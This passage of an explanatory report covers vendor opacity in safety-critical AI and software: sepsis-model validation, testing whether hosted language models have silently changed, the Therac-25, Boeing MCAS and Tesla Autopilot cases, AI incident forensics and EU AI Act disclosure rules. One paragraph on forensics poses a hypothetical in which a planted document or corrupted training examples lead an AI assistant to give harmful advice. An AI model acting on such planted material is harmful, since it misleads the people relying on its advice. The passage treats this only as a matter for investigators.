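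The timing of an evaluation also matters. Once staff can see the alerts, they may respond by ordering cultures and antibiotics, and the Sepsis-3 definition uses those same orders to decide who had a suspected infection. The orders that follow a false alarm can therefore help make it look correct. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by storing the model's scores but hiding them from clinicians. A hospital can do the same before it puts a product into use.

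None of this shows whether patients do better. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggested better outcomes with Epic's score. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after the alerts began. But it compared patients before and after the change and identified them from billing codes, so the odds may have fallen simply because staff had become more alert to sepsis and recorded more mild cases.

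The first model is still in use despite the evidence against it. Epic told Wong and colleagues that, as of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using it, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version.

### How many hospitals test what they buy

In a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 US hospitals, 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports these figures from an analysis by Paige Nong and colleagues. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to do such checks, according to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works.

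Newer figures from ONC, the US government's health-IT office, show some progress. In 2024, 71% of hospitals with predictive AI said they had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier. Another 11% said they had done so for only some or a few of their models, and 15% did not know. The share that said they had evaluated all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% to 57%.

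These results are self-reported, and only 51% of the hospitals invited in 2024 replied. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, hospitals reported what share of their models they had evaluated on local data. They were not asked how they had evaluated them. A hospital that had reproduced the first row of the Kamran table, with its AUROC of 0.87, could truthfully count that model as evaluated.

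Small deployers also see too few events to measure a product's accuracy precisely. Suppose a hospital sees 50 cases of sepsis in a year and the score catches 30 of them, or 60%. The margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 46% to 74%. A power station has even less data, since a generator may go years without a serious fault. Its engineers can count false alarms, but to learn how often the software misses a fault they need results pooled from many plants, which usually only the vendor has.

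### What vendors' documents leave out

A deployer that cannot test a product properly has to rely more on the vendor's documents. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) searched Epic's documents for 12 of its predictive models for 220 items that 15 published guidelines recommend reporting. The median document contained 39% of the applicable items.

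Many of the documents lacked information a buyer would need to judge reliability, such as tests at outside hospitals, measures of uncertainty or an account of how the model handled missing data. They often omitted results by race or sex too. A US rule later required vendors to disclose some of this information, though regulators have since moved to repeal it.

Counting the reported items gives each one equal weight, and no single guideline included all 220. The count also does not measure how well a product works. Epic could have correctly reported every item for its original sepsis model, and the model would have performed just as badly in Michigan. The document would still have been useful, because a reader who saw that Epic had defined the onset of sepsis by when the clinician intervened could have predicted the problem.

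Public documents for AI medical devices have similar gaps. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for each device it clears. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the summaries of 691 devices. About 47% of the summaries did not describe the study design, 53% did not give the training sample size, and 96% had no demographic information. Only 24% reported sensitivity, the share of true cases the device catches. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 summaries for transparency on a 17-point scale and found an average of 3.3.

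When a figure is missing from the public summary, the manufacturer may still have measured it and given it to the FDA in confidence, or may give it to hospitals that ask. A radiologist who has only the summary lacks the figure either way.

Many newer products run on a large general-purpose model from another company, so their vendors depend on that company's disclosures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores the developers of such models out of 100 for what they make public. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Developers disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use the models after release. The 2025 edition changed some indicators and added companies, so the fall does not necessarily mean that any one developer became more secretive.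 Like the count of Epic's items, the index measures how much a company discloses, not how well its model works.

### When the product changes without notice

A validation study or a vendor's document describes a product as it was on a certain date. This is a growing difficulty for hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, and that 85% of those had tools from a third party, meaning a source other than the hospital or its health-records supplier.

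If such a tool sends its text to a model on another company's servers, that company can change the model's weights or the hidden instructions sent with each request. It can also store the weights at lower precision to save computing power, or send some requests to a different version. The model's name may stay the same through all of these changes. The vendor that sold the tool may not know about them, in which case it cannot tell the hospital.

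Sometimes even the company hosting a model does not know that its answers have got worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults in Anthropic's systems that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different use. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's routine evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting. A list of model versions would not have revealed them either, because nobody had decided to change the model.

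Asking a language model the same question every month is not a reliable way to detect changes to it, because its answers can vary even when nothing has changed. Most services pick each word partly at random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He, 2025) reports 80 different texts from 1,000 identical requests even with that randomness turned off. The texts differed because the arithmetic depended slightly on how many requests the server was handling together.

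A tester therefore has to compare two collections of answers. Suppose an assistant reads the same maintenance ticket 100 times in March and calls it urgent 60 times. In April it does so 40 times out of 100. If nothing had changed, the best estimate of the underlying rate would be 50%, and the difference between two samples of this size would have a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.07

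The observed difference of 0.20 is 2.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about once in 200 tries, so the assistant has probably changed.

Longer answers need a measure of how similar two texts are. One common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. If k is the similarity between two answers, x and x′ are separate answers from March, and y and y′ are separate answers from April, then

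MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

MMD² is zero if answers from different months resemble each other as much as answers from the same month do. For the tickets, let k be 1 when two answers match and 0 when they differ. Two March answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and so do two April answers. A March answer matches an April answer with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. MMD² is then 0.52 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.08. To see whether 0.08 is large, the tester repeatedly shuffles the 200 answers into two random piles and counts how often the piles differ by at least that much.

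*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from companies that host Meta's Llama models with answers from the original weights, which Meta publishes. Of 31 hosted versions, 11 gave measurably different answers. When the researchers altered models themselves, the test typically caught about 77% of the alterations, using an average of ten answers per question. The test can show that a host is serving something different, but not what the host changed or whether the answers are worse. It also needs a trustworthy original for comparison. Customers of a closed model do not have one, so they can only compare newer answers with older ones and will miss any change made before their first sample.

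Whether a change matters depends on the task. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve. The share of its code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version wrapped the code in extra formatting marks. A programmer could easily delete the marks, but a vendor's software that fed the answer straight into another program could have stopped working. OpenAI had labelled the two versions by date, so customers could tell that they differed, but not how.

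Detecting a small change by counting answers takes many answers. If the share of tickets marked urgent moved from 50% to 52%, a tester would need roughly 10,000 answers from each month for an 80% chance of noticing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method, which uses the probabilities that some services report for each possible next word. These provide much more information than the chosen word alone. By tracking them for a single word of output, the researchers could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. However, many services do not release the probabilities, and the method may miss a fault that affects only a few requests. In the first phase of Anthropic's routing fault, a customer who sent 100 test requests would have had a 45% chance of reaching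 no affected server.

The check can be much simpler for a conventional scoring tool, such as the sepsis model or the invented generator formula. A deployer could store a few hundred past cases with their scores and have the vendor rerun them each month, rather than wait for matching readings to appear in its logs. Unless the software involves randomness, any difference in the scores would mean that something had changed. The vendor would have to agree in the contract to accept old cases.

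Stored cases also help distinguish a change in the product from a change in the patients or machines. If alerts double in a month while the stored cases score exactly as before, the engineer should look first at the plant and its sensors. Dutta and colleagues had a similar safeguard in their silent test. They found no drift in the sepsis model's weekly accuracy, and they could also state that its version and calibration had not changed during the test. Without the version record, steady accuracy would have been weaker evidence, because an update can make a model more accurate for some patients and less accurate for others without changing the average.

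## Accident investigations: what operators and investigators were not told

After an accident, investigators depend on the records that survive and the access that others allow them. Two well-documented cases, the Therac-25 radiation-therapy machine and MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, show the effects of vendor opacity without model opacity. Neither system used machine learning. Programmers wrote every rule, so an engineer with the code could, in principle, have worked out what either would do.

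### Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25, and eleven of the machines went into use in the US and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive radiation overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, nobody officially investigated the accidents. Leveson and Turner pieced together the standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from lawsuits and regulators' files.

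The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times as strong, because a metal filter absorbed so much of the radiation. A turntable moved the filter into place. If the machine fired at X-ray strength without the filter, the patient received the full beam. The previous model had separate circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this, but AECL relied on software for much of this protection in the Therac-25.

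Operators worked at a console outside the treatment room. When something went wrong, the screen often showed only "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual did not mention these codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explaining them. One therapist reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. After most faults, the operator could resume treatment by pressing P. One operator testified that her training had left her believing an overdose was virtually impossible.

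At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". Each time the operator pressed P to proceed, the same thing happened, until the machine had stopped five times. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. After a later accident, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted in a memo that the software gave no warning when radiation exceeded what the dose sensors could measure. Operators needed to know that a low reading could be false, but none of the error codes indicated this.

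AECL gave firm answers to hospitals that asked about overdoses. In June 1985 a physicist in Marietta, Georgia, asked whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam, and AECL's engineers called back three days later and said it could not. After the Hamilton accident, AECL told four US users to check the position of a component but did not say that a patient had been hurt. It blamed a faulty switch and said its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, although it told the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause. In February 1986 it told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that no other incidents had occurred.

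AECL may have believed that the machine was safe. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, with no justification. But AECL had investigated the Hamilton injury seven months before it wrote to Yakima. The hospitals lacked a record of known faults. AECL could have supplied this outside-the-box information without revealing any code.

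In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing an electron treatment when she typed X for X-rays out of habit. She moved the cursor back, changed the X to E and pressed return through the remaining fields. The console confirmed the settings. When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped with "Malfunction 54" and showed far less than the prescribed dose. A sheet at the hospital listed the code as "dose input 2". An AECL technician later said this meant the dose was either too high or too low. She pressed P, and the beam hit the patient again.

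AECL said that an overdose was impossible, that there had been no earlier accidents, and that the hospital might have an electrical problem. The hospital found no such problem and put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator saw the same code while treating another patient. Both patients died of their injuries.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator to repeat what she had done. They found that the fault depended on typing speed. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce the malfunction at will. AECL could not reproduce it until he explained how fast to type.

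Hager found the fault without the source code because he could keep trying on the same machine, running the same software, with an operator who remembered her keystrokes. AECL had the code but did not know how experienced operators used the console. The machine remained unsafe after his discovery, and a different programming error caused another overdose at Yakima in January 1987. AECL then recalled the machines and added hardware safeguards.

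### Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to compensate. The software read the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, from one of two sensors on the nose. If the reading was too high during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

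Pilots could counter this with a switch on the control column, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS would act again five seconds after they released the switch. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, compared with up to 0.6 degrees in an earlier version that Boeing had described to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Pilots who already flew the older 737 could switch to the MAX after a short computer course, with no simulator session.

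On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook, which normally warns of a stall, and alerts showed that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings differed. MCAS kept pushing the nose down, but nothing in the cockpit identified MCAS or showed that the two angle-of-attack sensors differed. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to have an alert for such a difference, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional gauge. Boeing had discovered the error in 2017 and had not told airlines. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

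Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, after its left sensor also began giving false readings.

The official reports agree that a false sensor reading caused MCAS to push both aircraft down, but they differ on how much else mattered. Indonesia's 2019 report listed nine contributing factors, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its absence from manuals and training, and the missing alert. The investigators also found that a US repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, and they could not confirm that Lion Air's engineers had tested it properly after fitting it. The crew had struggled to carry out checklists and to coordinate with each other.

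Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, blamed MCAS and attributed the sensor failure to an electrical fault present since the aircraft was built. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and its French counterpart objected. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but said that something, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor. Both agencies thought the report said too little about the crew, who had left the engines at take-off thrust.

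US inquiries focused more on Boeing and the FAA. In 2019 the NTSB found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an unwanted MCAS activation without simulating the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. A 2020 report by the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its management's lack of transparency, and poor oversight by the FAA. It described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result catastrophic. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA staff who decided what training pilots needed. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

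A flight the day before the Lion Air crash complicates the case for disclosure. Another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They had never heard of MCAS either, but with a third pilot in the cockpit they switched off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser and landed safely. Their log entry did not mention the shaking column or how they had stopped the nose from dropping, so the next crew lacked information that other pilots could have given them.

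The Ethiopian crew, by contrast, flew after Boeing and the FAA had warned airlines about the fault and told them to use those switches. The pilots did use them, but the aircraft was going so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser's wheel by hand. After they restored electric power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The written procedure the airline had received was not enough to save an aircraft flying that fast with several alarms going off at once.

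The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed both the software and the information given to pilots. MCAS now compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can overcome it by pulling back on the column. The sensor-disagreement alert works on every MAX, the manuals describe MCAS, and pilots train in a simulator. Because these changes came together, no one can tell from the aircraft's later safety record how much the disclosure contributed.

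### Benavides v. Tesla

In the next case, the vendor's product did use machine learning, and the vendor held the best evidence about the accident. The court's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, using neural networks to recognise objects, but the driver must supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and looked down. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

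McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed limit of 45 miles per hour on that road. The display had warned that cruise control would not brake. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked vehicle, but it gave no warning about them and did not apply its emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot shut off and showed a visual alert but gave no reason.

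The car packaged its camera and sensor data into a file called a snapshot and sent it to Tesla. The victims' lawyers began asking for crash data in May 2023. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla then searched its servers under two identifiers, found no snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent one. It told the plaintiffs and the court that it had handed over everything it had.

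A second copy was on the car's Autopilot computer, which the Florida Highway Patrol had kept. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car had marked this copy for deletion moments after the upload, as Teslas normally do. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the computer to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted.

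The plaintiffs obtained the computer in 2024. Tesla suggested switching it on to see what it held. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known as greentheonly, objected because this could trigger software updates that would overwrite the snapshot. He worked from a forensic copy instead and found the data within minutes, along with a record that Tesla had received the upload.

Tesla then admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy", while the plaintiffs accused it of concealment. A Tesla engineer testified that somebody at the company had probably acted to delete the copy in its central database. Judge Beth Bloom found Tesla negligent but was not persuaded that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence. She ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data.

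The hacker turned the snapshot into a video of what the car had detected. In it, the car recognised a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path through the Tahoe. At 62 miles per hour, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs said that separate log data showed the radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, nearly four seconds before impact. McGee acknowledged that a driver watching the road would have had a clear view from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds before impact.

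Tesla said the video proved that an attentive driver could have stopped, and the plaintiffs said it proved that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn McGee. Both claims can be true. The data did not settle whether the car should have braked. The parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled emergency braking, and the plaintiffs' engineering expert acknowledged that he had never concluded that emergency braking should have activated.

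In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). LAist reported that the $243 million was $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, arguing that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that evidence about Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant and had inflamed the jury.

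Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Engadget, *A judge ruled Tesla still has to pay $243 million*). Tesla appealed. The victims' side told the appeals court that the jury had heard enough evidence of defects and of misleading claims about Autopilot (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November 2026, Tesla was still asking that court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

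### Whether disclosure would have prevented the harm

Accident reports cannot show how often hidden information leads to harm, because they leave out cases where operators lacked the same information and no harm followed. Many accidents also go unreported. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study that found the FDA learned of less than 1% of deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions involving medical devices in hospitals.

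Settlements also keep evidence from becoming public. One Therac-25 lawsuit ended before lawyers could question the machine's only programmer, and Leveson and Turner never learned anything about that person's background. Tesla had settled at least four other lawsuits over alleged design flaws before the Benavides trial, according to Thadani and Siddiqui. The cases that become public may therefore be unusual in how badly the vendor behaved or how determined the victims were.

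It is also hard to say what operators would have done with better information. The second Tyler overdose is the clearest case for disclosure, because a hospital that knew of the burns in Hamilton would have had good reason to keep the machine out of use after its own first accident. But an independent lock on the turntable would have protected patients regardless of what the hospitals knew.

In the Tesla case, the missing snapshot delayed the investigation, but releasing it could not have prevented the crash because it did not exist until then. Giving the driver, McGee, more information beforehand might have prevented it, but he already knew that he was responsible for watching the road. Autopilot had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in the three months he had owned the car, and he often restarted it by stopping and putting the car back into gear. The plaintiffs' experts conceded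 that he might have been distracted and crashed even without Autopilot.

### What investigators can establish at each level of access

Hager could find the Therac-25 fault without AECL's code because he had the machine. Customers of a hosted model have no such machine to test. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a four-stage framework that sets out what investigators of AI incidents can do with each of three levels of access. They have not tested it on a collection of real investigations.

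| Stage | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Inputs, outputs and their timing | Logs, instructions to the model, retrieved documents, records of its actions, settings | All of these, plus weights, training data and training records |
| Preservation | Dated transcripts and the version name the vendor reports | Dated copies of the logs, document store and settings | Digitally signed copies of the weights and datasets |
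| Analysis | Repeated queries, or tests on a substitute model built to imitate the original | Matching records against each other and rerunning the parts within reach | Tracing behaviour to training examples, comparing weights with a known good version |
| Reporting | What the system did, with low confidence about why | A partial account of how the harm came about | A causal account, with the strongest support |

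Grey-box records can rule out causes even when they cannot identify the right one. In a hypothetical case involving a fraudulent product, a financial firm suspects that its AI assistant gave harmful advice because somebody planted a false document in the material it consults. The firm reruns the request with that document and does not get the harmful advice, so the document alone is an unlikely cause. The vendor then links the behaviour to corrupted training examples. A joint report should state the confidence in each finding separately, so that the vendor's stronger evidence about training does not make the firm's findings look more certain than they are.

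White-box access doesn't guarantee the right answer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat methods for tracing behaviour to training data as indicators rather than proof, because the methods are approximate in large models. AECL had white-box access to much simpler software and still blamed a switch. Investigators also have to consider that there may have been no attack and that the system may have worked as designed, as MCAS did when it responded to a false reading.

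At first, the Benavides plaintiffs had roughly what an outsider could observe, plus whatever Tesla chose to produce. The recovered snapshot later gave them something close to grey-box access. They learned what the car had detected and planned, but not how its networks had arrived at that plan.

### Which evidence disappears first

Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank evidence by how quickly it is likely to vanish:

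1. The model's working memory on the processor, which the next request may overwrite.
2. The full text or data given to the model for that request.
3. Messages travelling between the model and other systems.
4. The state of the surrounding software in the server's memory.
5. Logs of requests and responses.
6. The store of documents the model can consult.
7. Saved records of the actions an AI agent took, and its accumulated memory.
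8. The model's weights.
9. The training data and the records of how the developer used it.

They advise investigators to start with the most perishable evidence they can reach, even if more durable evidence would reveal more. The first three items are usually lost unless somebody was already recording them. The usual problem with logs is that nobody kept them, and legal duties to keep logs address this directly. The weights and training data last longest and often reveal most about the cause, but the vendor normally holds them.

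After a wrong recommendation at a power station, engineers should therefore start by saving the recommendation, the readings and documents behind it, and the settings in use at the time. Someone may correct a maintenance manual the next morning, so the current version may not be the one the model used. Engineers should also copy the storage of any local equipment before restarting or updating it. The snapshot in the Tesla survived for more than five years after the car marked it for deletion, but switching on the computer could have destroyed it in minutes.

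### When an update makes an incident impossible to reproduce

Even a perfect copy of the inputs may not reproduce the output. Suppose a language model gives a dangerous recommendation in response to 2% of identical requests. The chance that 100 repeats all look normal is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the model has not changed, the engineers can run more repeats, and after 300 the chance of missing the fault falls to about 0.2%.

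If the vendor has replaced the model since the incident, repeating the test more times does not help. Normal answers could mean that the fault was rare, that the update fixed it, or that the cause was somewhere else. A dangerous answer would not be conclusive either, because the new version might have a fault of its own. Hager did not have this problem because the Therac-25 ran the same software when he tested it as it had on the day of the accident.

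A version name helps investigators only if it is accurate and they can get it. In September 2026 a Tesla Model X crashed in Naples, Florida, killing a passenger. In its report to the US road-safety regulator, Tesla confirmed that its driver-assistance software was active but withheld the version as confidential commercial information, according to UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity during fatal crash in Florida*. Anyone relying on the published report cannot tell which version to examine.

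Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated record that ties each output to the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. For the generator tool, the vendor could attach a signed code to every alert. The code would identify the model, settings and documents without revealing their contents, and would show whether the tool had changed since the alert. Investigators could rerun the old version only if the vendor had kept it in working order.

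## What law and regulators require vendors to disclose

In the European Union and the United States, the law requires vendors to give most of the detailed information about an AI product to regulators, some of it to the organisation that buys the product, and very little to the person who works with it. The EU's AI Act requires the most disclosure, but its rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

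### Which products the EU AI Act covers

The Act's main disclosure duties concern "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and AI in medical devices that need outside certification. In July 2026 an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, narrowed the definition of a safety component. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that software used solely for performance, efficiency or convenience does not count, but software whose failure would endanger people still does.

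Failure prediction falls close to that line. Software that shuts down a turbine to protect staff is a safety component. Software that advises when to inspect a bearing may be one too if a missed fault could injure somebody, but the vendor could also present it as a maintenance aid. The vendor makes the initial judgement. If the product is not high-risk, the vendor does not have to write the technical file or instructions that the Act prescribes.

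The law firm Cooley reports that most of the high-risk provisions also no longer apply directly to AI built into machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add health and safety requirements for such AI to the EU's Machinery Regulation. Two AI tools in the same turbine hall could therefore come with quite different documents.

For products that are covered, the Act divides the information as follows.

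| Provision | What the Act requires | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | A technical file | Regulators and certification bodies |
| Article 12 | Automatic logs | Whoever controls them, and regulators on request |
| Article 13 | Instructions for use | The deployer |
| Article 14 | The means to monitor, interpret, override and stop the system | The operator |
| Article 25 | Information and technical access from suppliers of components | The vendor |
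| Article 26 | Reports of risks and serious incidents | The vendor and regulators, from the deployer |
| Article 53 and Annex XI | A technical file on a general-purpose model | Regulators on request |
| Article 53 and Annex XII | Documents on a general-purpose model's abilities and limits | Vendors that build on the model |

### The technical file

Before selling a high-risk system, the vendor must write a technical file. Annex IV lists its required contents, including the system's general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, and what the system is meant to optimise. The vendor must also record where the training data came from, how staff labelled and cleaned it, and what changes the vendor has made since. The file must include signed and dated test reports. An engineer would be able to check in this file whether a fault detector was trained on data from generators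 like the one at their site.

But the vendor writes the file for the authorities, which can ask for it for up to ten years after the product goes on sale. The deployer has no right to read it. It receives one part of the file, the instructions for use, but not the test reports.

Regulators may examine the training and test data as well as the file. They may also demand the source code if they need it to judge compliance and have exhausted what documents and tests can show. They must keep trade secrets confidential, so what they learn will not normally reach a control room.

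Vendors must also report serious incidents to the authorities, within two days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. While a vendor investigates, Article 73 bars it from altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it tells the authorities first. This helps preserve the version that failed, but it does not ban routine updates, and a vendor that has not yet heard of an incident may replace the model in good faith.

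### Instructions, logs and oversight

Article 13 sets the requirement that matters most to deployers, that a high-risk system be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately".

The Act does not define "interpret". On a narrow reading, a power company can interpret a fault score of 0.8 if it knows the scale, the alarm limit and how often such scores have been right. On a broader reading, it also needs to know why the tool gave this particular score. The vendor of the invented generator tool could probably keep its flag hidden under the narrow reading, but would probably have to disclose it under the broader one.

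The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create a danger. They must also describe the measures for human oversight and the maintenance the system needs. The vendor has to describe the input data only "when appropriate" and features that help explain an output only "where applicable", so a product without such features can still comply.

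Article 13 requires a vendor to disclose its system's accuracy and the metric used to measure it, but does not specify which predictions to count. That choice greatly changed the results for Epic's original sepsis score. A hospital that wants to know how well a score works before clinicians suspect sepsis will have to ask the vendor.

The instructions must also describe changes that the vendor had already planned when it first assessed the product's compliance. Article 20 requires the vendor to inform deployers, where applicable, when it corrects, disables or recalls a product that breaks the rules, but no article requires it to notify them before every update. A duty like Article 20's might have helped the hospitals that owned a Therac-25, although AECL could have argued, as it did at the time, that it had found no defect that would explain a patient's injury.

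Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically so that people can later identify risks and trace the system's behavior. It specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. For a fault detector or a sepsis score, it does not specify whether the log must include the model version, the inputs or the explanation shown on the screen.

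Vendors and deployers must each keep the logs under their own control for at least six months. If the tool runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may hold much of the log, and the Act gives the deployer no express right to a copy. Six months is also short for slow-moving equipment, where operators may have no chance to check whether an alarm was real until a planned outage. The lawyers in the Tesla case began asking for data four years after the crash.

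Article 14 is the only one of these provisions written mainly for operators. The vendor must supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its abilities and limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. These requirements apply only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". Awareness is a modest goal, since knowing about automation bias would not necessarily have helped the clinicians who followed Michigan's biased pneumonia model.

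Deployers also have duties under Article 26. They must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and check the input data they control. If they have reason to think the system is dangerous, they must stop using it and tell the vendor and the regulator. They can meet these duties only as well as their information allows. For example, a power company that does not know about the vendor's private data feed cannot check whether the feed is accurate.

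The Act does not require vendors to explain individual outputs to operators with feature attribution or any other post-hoc method, or to prove that an explanation is faithful. Article 86 gives some people, such as rejected job applicants, a right to have the deployer explain a decision about them, but it excludes critical infrastructure.

### Suppliers behind the vendor

Many vendors use components from other suppliers. Article 25 requires the vendor of a high-risk system and those suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the vendor needs to comply. This rule covers, for example, a company that sells an anomaly-detection module to a turbine maker, but not people who publish free, open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The information goes only to the vendor, and the deployer is not a party to the agreement.

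A deployer can legally become the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk product or substantially modifies it. The original vendor must then give the deployer the information and reasonable technical access it needs to comply. So a hospital could gain a stronger claim to information by taking on the vendor's legal responsibilities, which few hospitals would want.

Article 53 covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind many assistants. Developers of these models must give vendors that build on them enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. Annex XII lists the minimum: the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture and size, the formats and maximum length of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data.

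The list in Annex XII does not include test results, though a vendor might argue that it can't understand the model's limits without them. The developer must keep a file for regulators that records how it evaluated the model. It must also keep its documents up to date, but the Act does not require it to warn vendors before changing a model. A vendor may therefore have nothing to pass on to operators when its maintenance assistant starts to answer differently.

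These duties have applied since August 2025, and Cooley reports that the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. So for now, a vendor in Europe has clearer rights against the developer of its language model than a power company has against the vendor.

### Later dates and missing standards

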